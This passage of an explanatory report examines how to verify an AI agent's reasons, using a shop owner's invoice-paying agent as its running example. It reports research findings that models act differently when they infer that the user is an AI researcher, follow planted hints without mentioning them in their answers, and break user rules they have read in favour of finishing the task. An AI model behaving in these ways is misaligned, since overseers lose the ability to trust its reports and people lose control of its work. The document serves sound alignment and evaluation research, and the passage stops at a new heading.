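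Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, designed a method for reading and rewriting a model's beliefs about its user together. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as income, education and trust in AI.
2. A small add-on compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers.
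3. A second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, receives those numbers and answers the same questions.
4. Training adjusts the add-on until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

All of the second copy's information about the user must have come through the 128 numbers. Researchers can read them with a probe or change them and see what happens.

In September 2026, Holmov and colleagues reported results for three small open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting the 128 numbers changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one in 78% of tests. Making the same kind of change directly to the full activations worked in 21% of tests, and a random change of equal size worked in 13%. In Qwen3-8B, a random change produced the intended answer in 27% of tests, so an intervention's success rate is weak evidence unless it is compared with that of a random change.

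Most of these tests measured how the model answered questions about the user rather than how it acted for them. But some of the changes also altered its advice. When Holmov and colleagues changed the user's apparent income from middle to low, the model suggested cheaper travel. The user's apparent intentions also affected which requests it refused.

Two other findings by Holmov and colleagues bear on Mara's problem. Probes trained on conversations in which users stated a trait scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar conversations, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural ones. Models evidently represent a stated trait differently from one they infer. Their representations of different users were also mostly alike, with only about 20% specific to the individual. The shared part described a male, European, middle-income user with no politics and good intentions. This looks like a default guess in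 the models' activations, which Holmov and colleagues suspect reflects the conversations they used.

### A test for Mara's agent

Mara's agent could be paying because of the discount or because Harlow is a small firm, so a test would have to distinguish these two reasons inside the model. No published experiment has done this, but the experiments above suggest how one might.

The researchers would give the model payment histories from many invented shop owners. The histories wouldn't state the owners' reasons, since probes trained on stated facts do badly on inferred ones. After each history, the model would handle two new invoices, one from a two-person firm with no discount and one from a large mill with a discount. Paying the small firm early would show that the model had taken the supplier's size as a reason to pay early, and paying the mill early would show that it had taken the discount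 as one. The researchers could then train a probe to detect each reason. To check that the probes weren't just picking up on wording, they could train them on print shops, test them on restaurants, and compare them with a program that is given only the text.

Next, they would give the agent an ordinary Harlow invoice, with the discount, and suppress each reason in its activations. The payment dates should then depend on why it pays:

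| Reason suppressed | Agent pays for the discount | Agent pays because Harlow is small | Either reason is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Within a week | Within a week | Within a week |
| Discount | Day thirty | Within a week | Within a week |
| Small firm | Within a week | Day thirty | Within a week |
| Both | Day thirty | Day thirty | Day thirty |

The last column covers a complication that Yetman discusses. If lightning strikes a house at the same moment that a grease fire starts inside, preventing only one won't save the house. Similarly, if either reason is enough for the agent to pay early, suppressing only one changes nothing, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the suppressed reason played no part.

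Interventions can also change beliefs they weren't meant to change. When Holmov and colleagues changed one belief about the user in Llama-3.1-8B, the other beliefs they checked changed 37% of the time on average. Suppose an intervention on Mara's agent worked as well and spilled over as often, and the agent's payments followed its beliefs. If the agent paid because of the discount, suppressing its belief about the discount would delay the payment 78% of the time. If it paid because Harlow is small, the same intervention would still delay the payment 37% of the time. A delay would therefore favor the discount explanation by only 78 to 37, or about 2.1 to 1. This is only slightly stronger evidence than two passed tests provide against an agent that guesses right 70% of the time. The figures are only a rough guide because they come from broad traits in a small model, but they show that an intervention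 must reliably change the target belief without changing others.

If researchers already suspect that the discount is the reason, they can run most of this test by taking the discount off the invoice. That takes less work than an intervention, and the result is harder to misread. Looking inside the agent would be worth the trouble if it turned up a reason nobody had thought to test. The method of Holmov and colleagues can't do that, because someone has to list the attributes in advance. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder that accepts open questions, so a researcher could ask it why the user pays Harlow early, but they tested it only on traits such as gender, country and occupation.

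### Closed models and doubtful labels

If Mara's agent runs on a closed model, whose maker keeps the network private, she can read the agent's memory file but not its activations. Only the maker, or someone it gives access to, could run the probes and interventions.

Outsiders can study closed models only through their behavior, which may depend on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, found that leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can act differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher, for example by being less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. Claude Code makes this inference easy by putting the user's email address in the text the model reads. The effects vary between models and individuals, but a researcher testing an agent may not see quite the same behavior that Mara would.

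A researcher with access to an agent's activations still has to interpret them, and may give a pattern a label that is too narrow or wrong. Holmov and colleagues had separate names for a user's good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and friendly manner, but in all three models the four lay along almost the same direction in the activations. A researcher who had looked for only one of them would have found that direction and named it without knowing that the name was arbitrary. Choi and colleagues go further and allow that a model's "true" representation of a trait may not be well defined.

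In Mara's case, a pattern labeled "discount" might stand for any way of saving money, and one labeled "small firm" might stand for any supplier she has known for years. The labels and these other meanings would give the same results for Harlow but different results when a new two-person supplier sent its first bill, so the researchers would have to check their labels with further test cases.

The biggest gap is in what researchers have chosen to read about users from models. Most published work concerns broad traits such as age and gender. Some comes closer to the user's thinking. Holmov and colleagues' list includes whether the user wants the truth or only confirmation, and *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) studies how models track a user's beliefs during a conversation. But a person's reason for a particular habit is much more specific than any of these. A probe for such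 reasons would need many examples labeled with the reason the model had inferred, and for now researchers would have to get those labels by watching what the model does when different reasons would lead to different actions.

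## Whether observed actions can single out the right reason

Harlow is a small firm, it is in the same town as Mara's shop, and it offers a discount for early payment. An agent that pays it within a week could be acting on any of these three facts. Here is when it would pay five different invoices under each reason:

| Invoice | Discount | Small firm | Local firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow, with the discount | Within a week | Within a week | Within a week |
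| Harlow, no discount | Day thirty | Within a week | Within a week |
| Large mill in another city, with a discount | Within a week | Day thirty | Day thirty |
| Large ink company in town, no discount | Day thirty | Day thirty | Within a week |
| Two-person firm in another city, no discount | Day thirty | Within a week | Day thirty |

An ordinary Harlow invoice doesn't rule out any of the possible reasons. Removing the discount exposes an agent that pays early to get it, but can't distinguish a preference for small firms from a preference for local ones. The two-person firm in another city is the best single test, because only an agent that favors small firms would pay it early. The mill is still worth including because it would catch an agent that pays early if either the firm is small or there is a discount. That agent would get the other four invoices right.

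If the agent gets all five right, Mara can rule out the discount and the location as its reasons. But if the three invoices it paid early were for less than $2,000 and the two it left until day thirty were for more, it may simply pay small bills early. Mara can rule this out by giving all five invoices the same total, but the agent could still be paying early whenever the owner has signed the invoice by hand.

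A little counting shows how far this can go. Three yes-or-no facts (whether there is a discount, whether the firm is small and whether it is local) make 2^3 = 8 kinds of invoice. A rule has to choose early or late payment for each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Five tests leave 8 of them, and testing the other three kinds would leave one. But if the size of the bill might matter too, there are 16 kinds of invoice and 65,536 rules, and those eight tests leave 256. With *n* facts and *k* different tests, the number of rules that still fit is

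2^(2^*n* − *k*)

With 20 facts, Mara would have more than a million kinds of invoice to test. Nearly all the remaining rules are absurd, but it is hard to say why we can ignore them.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave this problem its best-known form in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains in detail. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic replies that the answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

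*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples."

Mara's agent could be following a rule like quus, such as paying small firms within a week until the end of next year and on day thirty after that. No test she ran before the change would reveal it.

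Kripke's skeptic, however, goes beyond a shortage of evidence and argues that no fact about you, including any fact about your mind, settles which function you meant. If that is right, looking inside an agent wouldn't settle which rule it follows either, so the quus example gives no reason to prefer looking inside to testing. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as answering that we may say someone means "plus" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases, and Mara's test works in much the same way.

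People can also dismiss quus as contrived, but the discount is harder to dismiss because it is as simple as Mara's real reason and probably more common. In practice, her problem is sensible rival explanations like this one, and there are far fewer of those than contrived ones.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) distinguishes rules that *fit* behavior, by describing it correctly, from rules that also *guide* it, by causing it. He imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English with different systems of grammar. Both systems allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both systems therefore fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Likewise, the discount rule and the small-firm rule both fit Mara's past payments, but only the small-firm rule guides her.

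Her problem is easier than Quine's because her two rules give different results when the discount ends, while his two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky held that native speakers nonetheless follow one particular system without being able to state it. Quine replied that this claim makes sense only if it connects with something speakers would observably do, beyond accepting the same sentences. He thought that asking speakers which grammar is the real one would not help, because we don't yet know what would make their answer right.

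### Correcting one belief to see what else changes

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such evidence in 1981, and Martin Davies refined the proposal in 1987. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) goes through their example, a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald" and "is happy". Together they make 100 sentences. Three theories assign the same meanings to all of them:

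- **T1** is a list of the 100 sentences, with the meaning of each.
- **T2** gives the meaning of each name and each predicate, plus one rule for combining them.
- **T3** also covers each name and predicate, but builds the combining rule into each predicate separately.

Speakers who relied on any of these theories would understand the same sentences. Evans suggests looking at how they gain and lose that understanding. A speaker who relies on the list could forget what "Harry is bald" means and nothing else, but one who relies on T2 and forgets what "bald" means will no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain it. Learning one new name would let the T2 speaker understand ten new sentences at once.

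Davies showed that patterns of loss can mislead. Suppose a speaker has memorized the list, with each sentence stored in its own cell of a ten-by-ten grid in the brain, and nutrients reach the cells along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets ten sentences that share a word, as if they had lost their knowledge of that word. But the speaker never had separate knowledge of the word, and the sentences were lost together only because their cells shared a nutrient supply.

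The same could happen with an agent's memory. Suppose Mara's agent keeps its notes on small suppliers in one folder, with a separate line for when to pay each one. If she deletes the folder, the agent no longer pays any of them early. She might conclude that it had lost a single belief about small firms, when it had only lost a list of separate payment instructions.

Davies therefore looked at *revision*, meaning which other sentences change when a speaker changes one part of the theory. Revision can even distinguish T2 from T3. A change to the combining rule would spread to all 100 sentences under T2, but under T3 the speaker would have to make it once for each predicate.

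This suggests a test for Mara. She leaves the discount on Harlow's invoices, corrects one thing that the agent might believe, and watches which payments move:

| What the agent learns | Agent that pays for the discount | Agent that pays because the firm is small | Agent that just has a note to pay Harlow early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara no longer cares about early-payment discounts | Harlow moves to day thirty, along with other suppliers that offer discounts | No change | No change |
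| Small suppliers no longer need their money early | No change | Harlow moves to day thirty, along with other small suppliers | No change |

The test resembles suppressing a reason in a model's activations, but Mara can run it without access to its internals. She can also try each correction on a fresh copy of the agent, which she couldn't do with a human speaker, who would remember the earlier corrections.

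She would need to be careful about how the agent learns the new fact. If she tells the agent that small suppliers can wait, it may take this as a hint to pay them later, even if it had never considered their size before. It would be better to put the news in an email that the agent will come across in its work. She should also try an irrelevant correction, such as a supplier's new telephone number, to see whether any news at all makes the agent reconsider its payments.

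Even a clean result leaves room for doubt. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there couldn't be another nutrient story, in which the right pattern of revision also has the wrong cause. The philosopher Crispin Wright objected that such patterns might show sensitivity to the form of words rather than their meaning. His objection suggests another test for Mara's agent, which is to replace the label "small business" in a supplier's file with the statement that two sisters run the firm from a garage. If the agent is merely reacting to the label, it should then treat the firm differently.

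Evans did not think that tacit knowledge of grammar was a kind of belief, because a speaker can use it only for speaking and understanding, while a belief can serve any number of purposes. Wright (1986) illustrates the difference with a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. The rat can only avoid the food, but a person who believes it is poisonous might also keep it from her family, or eat a little each day to build up resistance.

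An agent that pays Harlow early may be like the rat. To find out, Mara could test it on tasks that don't involve payment dates but where Harlow's lack of cash matters. She could ask which supplier to pay first in a month when the shop can't pay them all, whether to withhold Harlow's money during a dispute over a damaged delivery, or whether to agree when Harlow wants a deposit. An agent that knew why Mara pays early could use that reason to answer each question, whereas a note to pay within a week wouldn't help. An agent that thought she was after a discount would find it hard to get them all right.

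### What behavior shows about what a person wants

Researchers in machine learning study the same problem with *reward functions*, which score how good each situation is. A *policy* specifies what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function from their behavior.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are always infinitely many, including the one that is zero everywhere, because under it all policies earn the same reward.

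Mara's case shows how this happens. Let *w*_d, *w*_s and *w*_l be how much a discount, a small firm and a local firm each add to the value of paying early, and let 1 be the value of keeping the money until day thirty. She pays an ordinary Harlow invoice early if

*w*_d + *w*_s + *w*_l > 1

Weights of (2, 0, 0) satisfy this and describe someone who cares only about discounts. So do (0, 2, 0), for someone who cares only about small firms, and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), for someone who needs all three reasons together. If she also pays early without the discount, then *w*_s + *w*_l > 1, which rules out the first and third sets of weights.

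New situations therefore narrow the possibilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can work out a person's reward function, apart from an added constant, if the person chooses better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best. The observer can do this from behavior in environments that differ enough, or by seeing the same person act with two different degrees of patience about the future.

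All this takes for granted that we know how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They represent a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

*p*(*R*) = π

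For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Someone's behavior therefore fits every possible reward function. An agent that has to act on one of them can't make itself safe by choosing cautiously, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

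One of these explanations is the opposite of the truth. Suppose the real Mara wants Harlow to do well and acts sensibly, while an imaginary Mara wants Harlow to fail but always does the reverse of what would achieve this. Both make the same payments on every invoice, so no new case can tell them apart, as it could with the reasons in the table.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The opposite explanation is nearly as simple as the true one, because reversing both parts takes only a few more symbols. Some useless explanations, such as that Mara wants nothing and merely has these habits, are among the simplest of all. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to include all her particular biases.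 Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but leave it as a conjecture.

The result matters less if Mara only wants an agent that does what she would do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can already predict all her actions, so the agent could copy them. The result becomes a problem when the agent should do better than she does. Suppose she paid Harlow on day nineteen last August. She may have forgotten while she was on vacation, or she may think Harlow can wait in the summer. If the agent treats the late payment as a mistake, it will pay within a week next August, but if it treats it as a preference, it will wait. The agent can't work out which to do from her payments alone.

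People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that people who pay late during a vacation have usually forgotten. Mara could also tell the agent that paying late was a mistake. Believing her is also an assumption, and it isn't always safe, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

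Mara has the same difficulty when she watches the agent. If it pays Harlow on day thirty, it may be trying to get the discount, or it may have learned that Harlow can't wait but made a mistake with the transfer.

### A driving test for agents

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask an easier question. They don't try to discover exactly what an agent wants, only whether it will do well enough by a particular person's standards. They compare this to a driving test, which doesn't measure everything about a driver but can be short and the same for everyone. In their terms, an agent is *aligned* to within ε if, from any starting point,

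(best result possible for the person) − (result the agent achieves) ≤ ε

With ε = 0, the agent is exactly aligned. Brown and colleagues then define two sets of reward functions:

- The *consistent reward set* of a policy contains every reward function that makes the policy optimal.
- The *aligned reward set* of a person's reward function contains every reward function whose optimal policies are *all* optimal for the person too.

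Suppose an agent's reward function gives every payment date the same value. Paying Harlow early is then optimal, as is paying on any other date, so the reward function is consistent with Mara's payments. But the agent could just as well pay Harlow on day thirty next time, so its reward function is not in the aligned set. Matching Mara's past payments shows only that the agent's reward function is in the consistent set, while a test has to establish that it is in the aligned set.

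If the tester can only watch what the agent does in a fixed environment, no finite number of tests can establish exact alignment. Brown and colleagues prove this with an agent that acts at random. If each invoice offers two choices and only one is right, the agent passes *n* tests with probability (1/2)^*n*, which is never zero. For 20 invoices, that is about one in a million, so the tests would almost certainly catch this agent. But an agent that chooses wrongly on only one invoice in 100 would pass the same 20 tests 82% of the time.

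Exact verification becomes possible under further assumptions. The agent must be *rational*, meaning that every action it takes is the best, or tied for the best, according to some reward function. That reward function must be *linear*, a weighted sum of features such as the discount and the size of the firm, and the person must use the same features. The tester can then use any of four kinds of question:

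1. What weight does the agent give each feature?
2. What reward does it give particular situations?
3. How much reward does it expect from then on, starting from particular situations and actions?
4. Which of two courses of events does it prefer?

With enough answers to questions of the second or third kind, the tester can calculate the weights. Preferences only narrow down the possible weights, but the tester can stop once all the remaining ones are in the aligned set.

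Under these assumptions, Mara needs only two questions for her three facts, provided that none of the facts ever counts *against* early payment. She asks the agent when it would prefer to pay:

- a two-person firm in another city, without a discount. If it prefers to pay early, *w*_s > 1.
- a large local firm, with a discount. If it prefers day thirty, *w*_d + *w*_l < 1.

The first answer shows that a firm being small is enough reason to pay early. The second shows that a discount and a local address together are not. These two answers determine the right date for all eight kinds of invoice. The five invoices in the table could not, because none came from a large local firm with a discount. An agent with weights of 0.6 for the discount, 2 for a small firm and 0.6 for a local firm would handle all five correctly but wrongly pay such a firm early. Without the assumption that reasons add up,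 Mara would have to test all eight kinds.

Brown and colleagues found similarly short tests in simple simulations. In one, an agent crosses an island made of squares, gaining 50 points for reaching the goal and losing 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each square of water. Two questions about preferred routes were enough to verify whether any rational agent was aligned. They also tried asking only what the agent would do in well-chosen squares. This took little effort and was often accurate, but some misaligned agents could pass.

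In a driving simulation, the tester had to learn the reward function from preferences. The best tests were 100% accurate when a program supplied the preferences, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot where real people supplied them, accuracy was 72%. The pilot result matters more for Mara, because a test would have to get her own preferences right.

### Two environments built for the purpose

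A test in one environment may not cover others. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build environments from scratch needs only two to cover every environment where the situations and the person's reward function are the same. The reward function doesn't have to be linear.

The method resembles finding out how much someone values an outcome by offering bets. Suppose Mara rates outcomes from 0, for Harlow going out of business, to 1, for everyone getting paid on time. She rates Harlow getting its money two weeks late at 0.70, and she wants to check that the agent's rating is within 0.05 of hers. In each environment, the agent can accept the late payment or gamble between the best outcome and the worst:

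| | Chance of the best outcome if it gambles | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 65% | Accept the late payment |
| Second environment | 75% | Gamble |

If the agent makes both choices correctly and agrees with Mara about the best and worst outcomes, its rating of a late payment must be between 0.65 and 0.75. The two environments offer a similar choice for every other outcome. Brown and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses correctly in both environments must also agree with the person about which outcomes are best and worst. Its ratings are then close to the person's for every outcome, which limits how badly it can do in an untested environment.

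Even with only two environments, the tester needs to know what the agent would do in every situation in both, so with 1,000 situations there are nearly 2,000 choices to check. The proof also puts the agent's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing by the difference between its best and worst rewards. That difference is zero for an agent that is indifferent to everything, so the division is impossible, and such an agent could pass by luck.

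The hardest requirement for Mara to meet is that the tester must already have a number for every outcome. If she could rate everything that might happen to her suppliers, little of her knowledge would still be tacit.

### Which assumptions hold for a language model

Brown and colleagues worked with grid worlds and simulated cars, and a language-model agent fits their assumptions poorly.

Such an agent is probably not rational in their sense, because it sometimes fails tasks it can do. With the private documents that Tian and colleagues gave it, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 9 of its 60 attempts at tasks it passed on other attempts. A reward function that is indifferent between passing and failing would fit these results, but it would fit any others equally well, so it would not help a tester predict what the agent will do. Testers can allow for occasional mistakes by repeating cases and accepting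 a small error rate, but then they no longer have a proof of exact alignment.

The assumption of shared features is also doubtful. Mara and her agent both read the invoice, but the agent may respond to something on it she has never noticed, such as the wording of a reminder. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as we like, including ones a neural network has learned, and that a test may still be useful if the person's and the agent's features match only roughly. This is reasonable, but the exact guarantee covers only the features in the test. If the reminder's wording isn't one of them, Mara's two questions won't reveal that it matters to the agent.

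The effects of different reasons don't always add together, either. Mara might pay small firms early unless they are part of a larger group, in which case their size makes no difference. A tester can handle this by adding a feature for "small and independent", but someone has to think of it first. If the tester adds a feature for every possible combination, the number of cases to check grows as quickly as it did without the assumption that effects add together.

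The ability to build environments carries over best. A tester can give an agent an invented mailbox, suppliers and bank account, and run thousands of copies. A tester can also easily ask a language model about its preferences, but the answers are useful only if the agent acts on the preferences it states.

### What a finite test can establish

A test can still rule out specific alternative reasons. The tester lists the reasons an agent might have, works out what each would lead it to do, and chooses cases where those actions differ. If the agent doesn't pay the mill early, it isn't paying early for every discount. Repeating the case guards against a chance result. The test may miss reasons that aren't on the list, so it helps to have several people add to it, especially people who know why a stranger might pay Harlow early.

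A test can also measure how reliable an agent is over a stated range of cases. Suppose Mara draws 300 invoices at random from the kind she expects next year, and the agent handles all of them correctly. Then she can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such invoices wrong, without assuming anything about its reasons or whether it is rational.

However, random cases are a poor way to find a wrong reason. If only one invoice in 500 reveals that the agent is acting to get the discount, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 random invoices will. The agent would then pass with a true error rate below 1%, but the mistake would fall on the one supplier that can't afford it. Mara therefore needs specially chosen invoices to find out why the agent goes wrong, in addition to the random ones that measure how often it does.

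Defenders of testing are right that if two reasons lead to the same action in every case that will ever come up, it makes no difference to Harlow which one the agent has. But their opponents are right that nobody can list those cases in advance. The 300 invoices give no evidence of what the agent will do if a large company buys Harlow, unless Mara included a supplier that had just been bought.

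## Whether an agent that can state the knowledge will use it

An agent's explanation could cover cases that a test leaves out, such as a deposit or a takeover, because Mara can work out from the reason what her agent should do in them. Suppose she asks why it pays Harlow early, and it answers that Harlow is a two-person firm that cannot wait for its money. Mara has the same reason, but the agent might still not act on it.

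This could happen in two ways. The agent may know the fact about Harlow but fail to use it when it matters. Or it may be paying early to get the discount and giving Mara the other reason because it sounds better.

### Facts an agent recalls only when asked

In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems in July 2026. In one exchange, a simulated user told an assistant using xMemory, one of the six, that she had a tree-nut allergy. Dozens of conversations later, the assistant could still name the allergy, but when she asked for a macaron recipe, it gave her one with 110 grams of almond flour. It also added a mango filling because it remembered that she loved mango.

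Such systems store what the user says as notes outside the language model. When a request arrives, the system converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the notes with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the model's input. A request for macarons doesn't resemble a note about nuts. Almond flour connects the two, but neither text mentions it. The model can state what macarons contain, but the only notes in its input are those the search has already chosen.

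An agent that recommends the almond flour might have failed for any of three reasons:

- It never stored the allergy.
- It doesn't know that macarons contain almonds.
- It stored the allergy, but its search didn't find the note.

Li and colleagues built InMind, a set of 125 tasks, to distinguish whether an agent can state a fact about a user from whether it will use that fact. Each task has a fact about the user, a direct question that asks for the fact, and an indirect question whose correct answer depends on it. In one, a user preparing for a pilot's medical exam later asks about taking antihistamines, which can impair flying. In another, a user with a pending application for US residence asks about a short trip to Canada, which could put the application at risk. Experts checked every task, and in 113 tasks the connection between the fact and the indirect question comes from a public source,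 such as a food-safety agency.

For each task, Li and colleagues inserted the fact into a long series of conversations, let the memory system process 38 more, and asked both questions. The direct question shows whether the system stored the fact. As a control, they also put the fact right in front of the model, which shows whether it can make the connection. Finally, they checked whether the system's search had brought up the fact for the indirect question. The model was GPT-5-mini throughout. These are the results, in percent, with the stronger of two search methods:

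| Memory | Direct questions right | Fact reached the model on indirect questions | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in front of the model | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Simple search of past conversations | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| xMemory | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
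| Short profile, always in view | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |

The model answered 84.0% of the indirect questions correctly when it was given the relevant fact, so it could usually connect the fact to the question. Most systems had also stored the facts, since they could produce them on request. But the search retrieved the fact for at most 12% of the indirect questions, so it was the main problem.

Neither more searches nor a stronger search method solved the problem. A-RAG can search up to fifteen times, but to find the allergy it would first have to infer that an allergy might be relevant. The stronger search method, which represents each text with eight times as many numbers as the weaker one, found the needed fact more often in all six systems, but never in more than 12% of tasks.

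A text file about the user, at most 200 lines long, did raise the score, to 68.8%. GPT-5-mini rewrote the file after each conversation and had all of it in context for every answer. However, a profile helps only if it contains the right facts. MemoryOS also keeps a profile in context, but that profile seldom contained the fact the model needed. As the history grows, the system has to select which facts to keep in context before anyone knows which will matter.

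The low scores do not show how often such systems fail in everyday use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the question closely enough for an ordinary search to find it. GPT-5-mini graded the answers. An expert who reviewed 100 of its grades for indirect questions found 15 too generous and none too strict, so the true scores, including the 84.0%, are probably somewhat lower.

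Some of the correct answers were also default guesses. A-RAG, for example, mentioned that macarons contain almonds without having found the allergy. Li and colleagues graded the answers again, ignoring whether the fact had reached the model. With the weaker search method, HippoRAG 2, the needed fact was found in only 1 of the 125 tasks, but 31 answers contained the right warning. When the model was given the fact, it gave the right warning in 107 tasks. A right warning was therefore only about 3.5 times as likely with the fact as with HippoRAG 2's search. An agent that gave every user every possible warning would score very well, because no task penalizes needless warnings.

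### Why asking what it remembers is misleading

If Mara asks her agent what it knows about Harlow, a two-person paper supplier, the agent searches its notes for the name, finds the right one, and answers correctly. Then a large customer pays late, and Mara tells the agent to hold all outgoing payments until the end of the month. Her request doesn't mention Harlow or resemble the note about it, so the agent may hold Harlow's payment with the rest.

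Li and colleagues point out that people decide how far to trust an agent by asking what it remembers, which is the one thing these systems do well. In the table, A-Mem answered 100% of the direct questions correctly and the short profile answered 98.4%, so a direct question can hardly distinguish them. But the profile got 68.8% of the indirect questions right, compared with 9.6% for A-Mem, so a correct answer to an indirect question is about seven times as likely from the profile as from A-Mem.

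Teach-back has the same weakness if the patient only repeats the lesson, which is one reason to have her show how she uses the inhaler. Mara should likewise give the agent a task where Harlow's lack of cash matters but Harlow isn't mentioned, such as planning payments for a month when money is short.

She could avoid the search problem by putting the fact in the agent's instruction file, where it would always be in view, but the agent still might not act on it.

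### Rules an agent reads and breaks

A user complains that a coding agent has left temporary files behind again and tells it to delete them before stopping. The agent stores the correction and retrieves it during the next task, but still leaves files behind. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) measured how often agents retrieve a correction and then fail to follow it.

They started with 32 long records of one person's work with coding agents. From cases in which an agent had gone against one of the person's corrections, they made 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check. The instructions for each task left out the preference. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

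| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes found by the memory system Mem0 | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

The agents followed almost a third of the preferences without knowing about them, so guessing accounts for that much compliance. Compliance rose by about 23 percentage points when the agents could see the rules, but they still broke nearly half of the rules. A failed search can't explain these violations, because the rules were in the text that the agents read. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plans, then failed to carry it out. Others treated the rule as less important than finishing the task.

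The percentages cover only one person's preferences, and Zhou and colleagues chose ones that had caused repeated trouble, so other preferences may be easier to follow. Agents did much better at using what they knew in *SWE-Clar*. When they had explained a requirement correctly, the software they built usually met it, perhaps because meeting the requirements was the task itself rather than a condition on how to do it.

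Zhou and colleagues also built a system, TellOnce, that turns a correction into a rule and notes when the rule applies. Where it can, it also writes a check for the rule and asks the agent to revise work that fails. They tested it with simulated users who corrected the agents during practice tasks and then gave no more feedback. On one set of new tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 99.8% of questions without memory, 83.1% with Mem0, 49.8% with the relevant rules given as text, and 34.7% with the full TellOnce system.

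The agent's task score hardly changed, at 77.4% without memory and 77.2% with TellOnce. This score alone would not have shown the difference in how well the agent followed its user's wishes.

A check would help Mara with the rule to pay Harlow within a week, since a program can read payment dates. But the check doesn't take the reason for the rule into account, so if a large company bought Harlow, the check would still require early payment even if the agent knew the reason no longer applied.

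### Reasons an agent leaves out

An agent can also act on one reason and state another. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the action. Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers seldom know the real reasons. They often get around this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model picks C only when the hint is there, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

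Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic researchers used planted hints to test such models in 2025, and found that the models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), from March 2026, compares the reasoning with the final answer, where the difference can be dramatic. These three models showed the largest gaps:

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning | Mentioned it in its answer |
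|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint, even though it appeared in the reasoning. If Mara's agent keeps a record of its reasoning, she should read that as well as the summary it sends her.

The rates depend on the grading method. Overall, models acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time when Claude Sonnet was the judge, and 82.6% of the time under a second method that combined pattern matching with another language model. The two methods disagreed most about hints that revealed what the user wanted to hear. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that gave them a chance to break a rule. Mara should therefore be careful not to reveal which explanation she is hoping for.

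*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) took another approach, inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning that told it to leave something out of its answer. One gave a mild excuse for not mentioning Einstein, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and another declared a hatred of humans. The inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models did not admit it. A model might be more candid about reasons it came up with itself, but the result is a warning against treating an agent's later explanation of its actions as a record of what happened.

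### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

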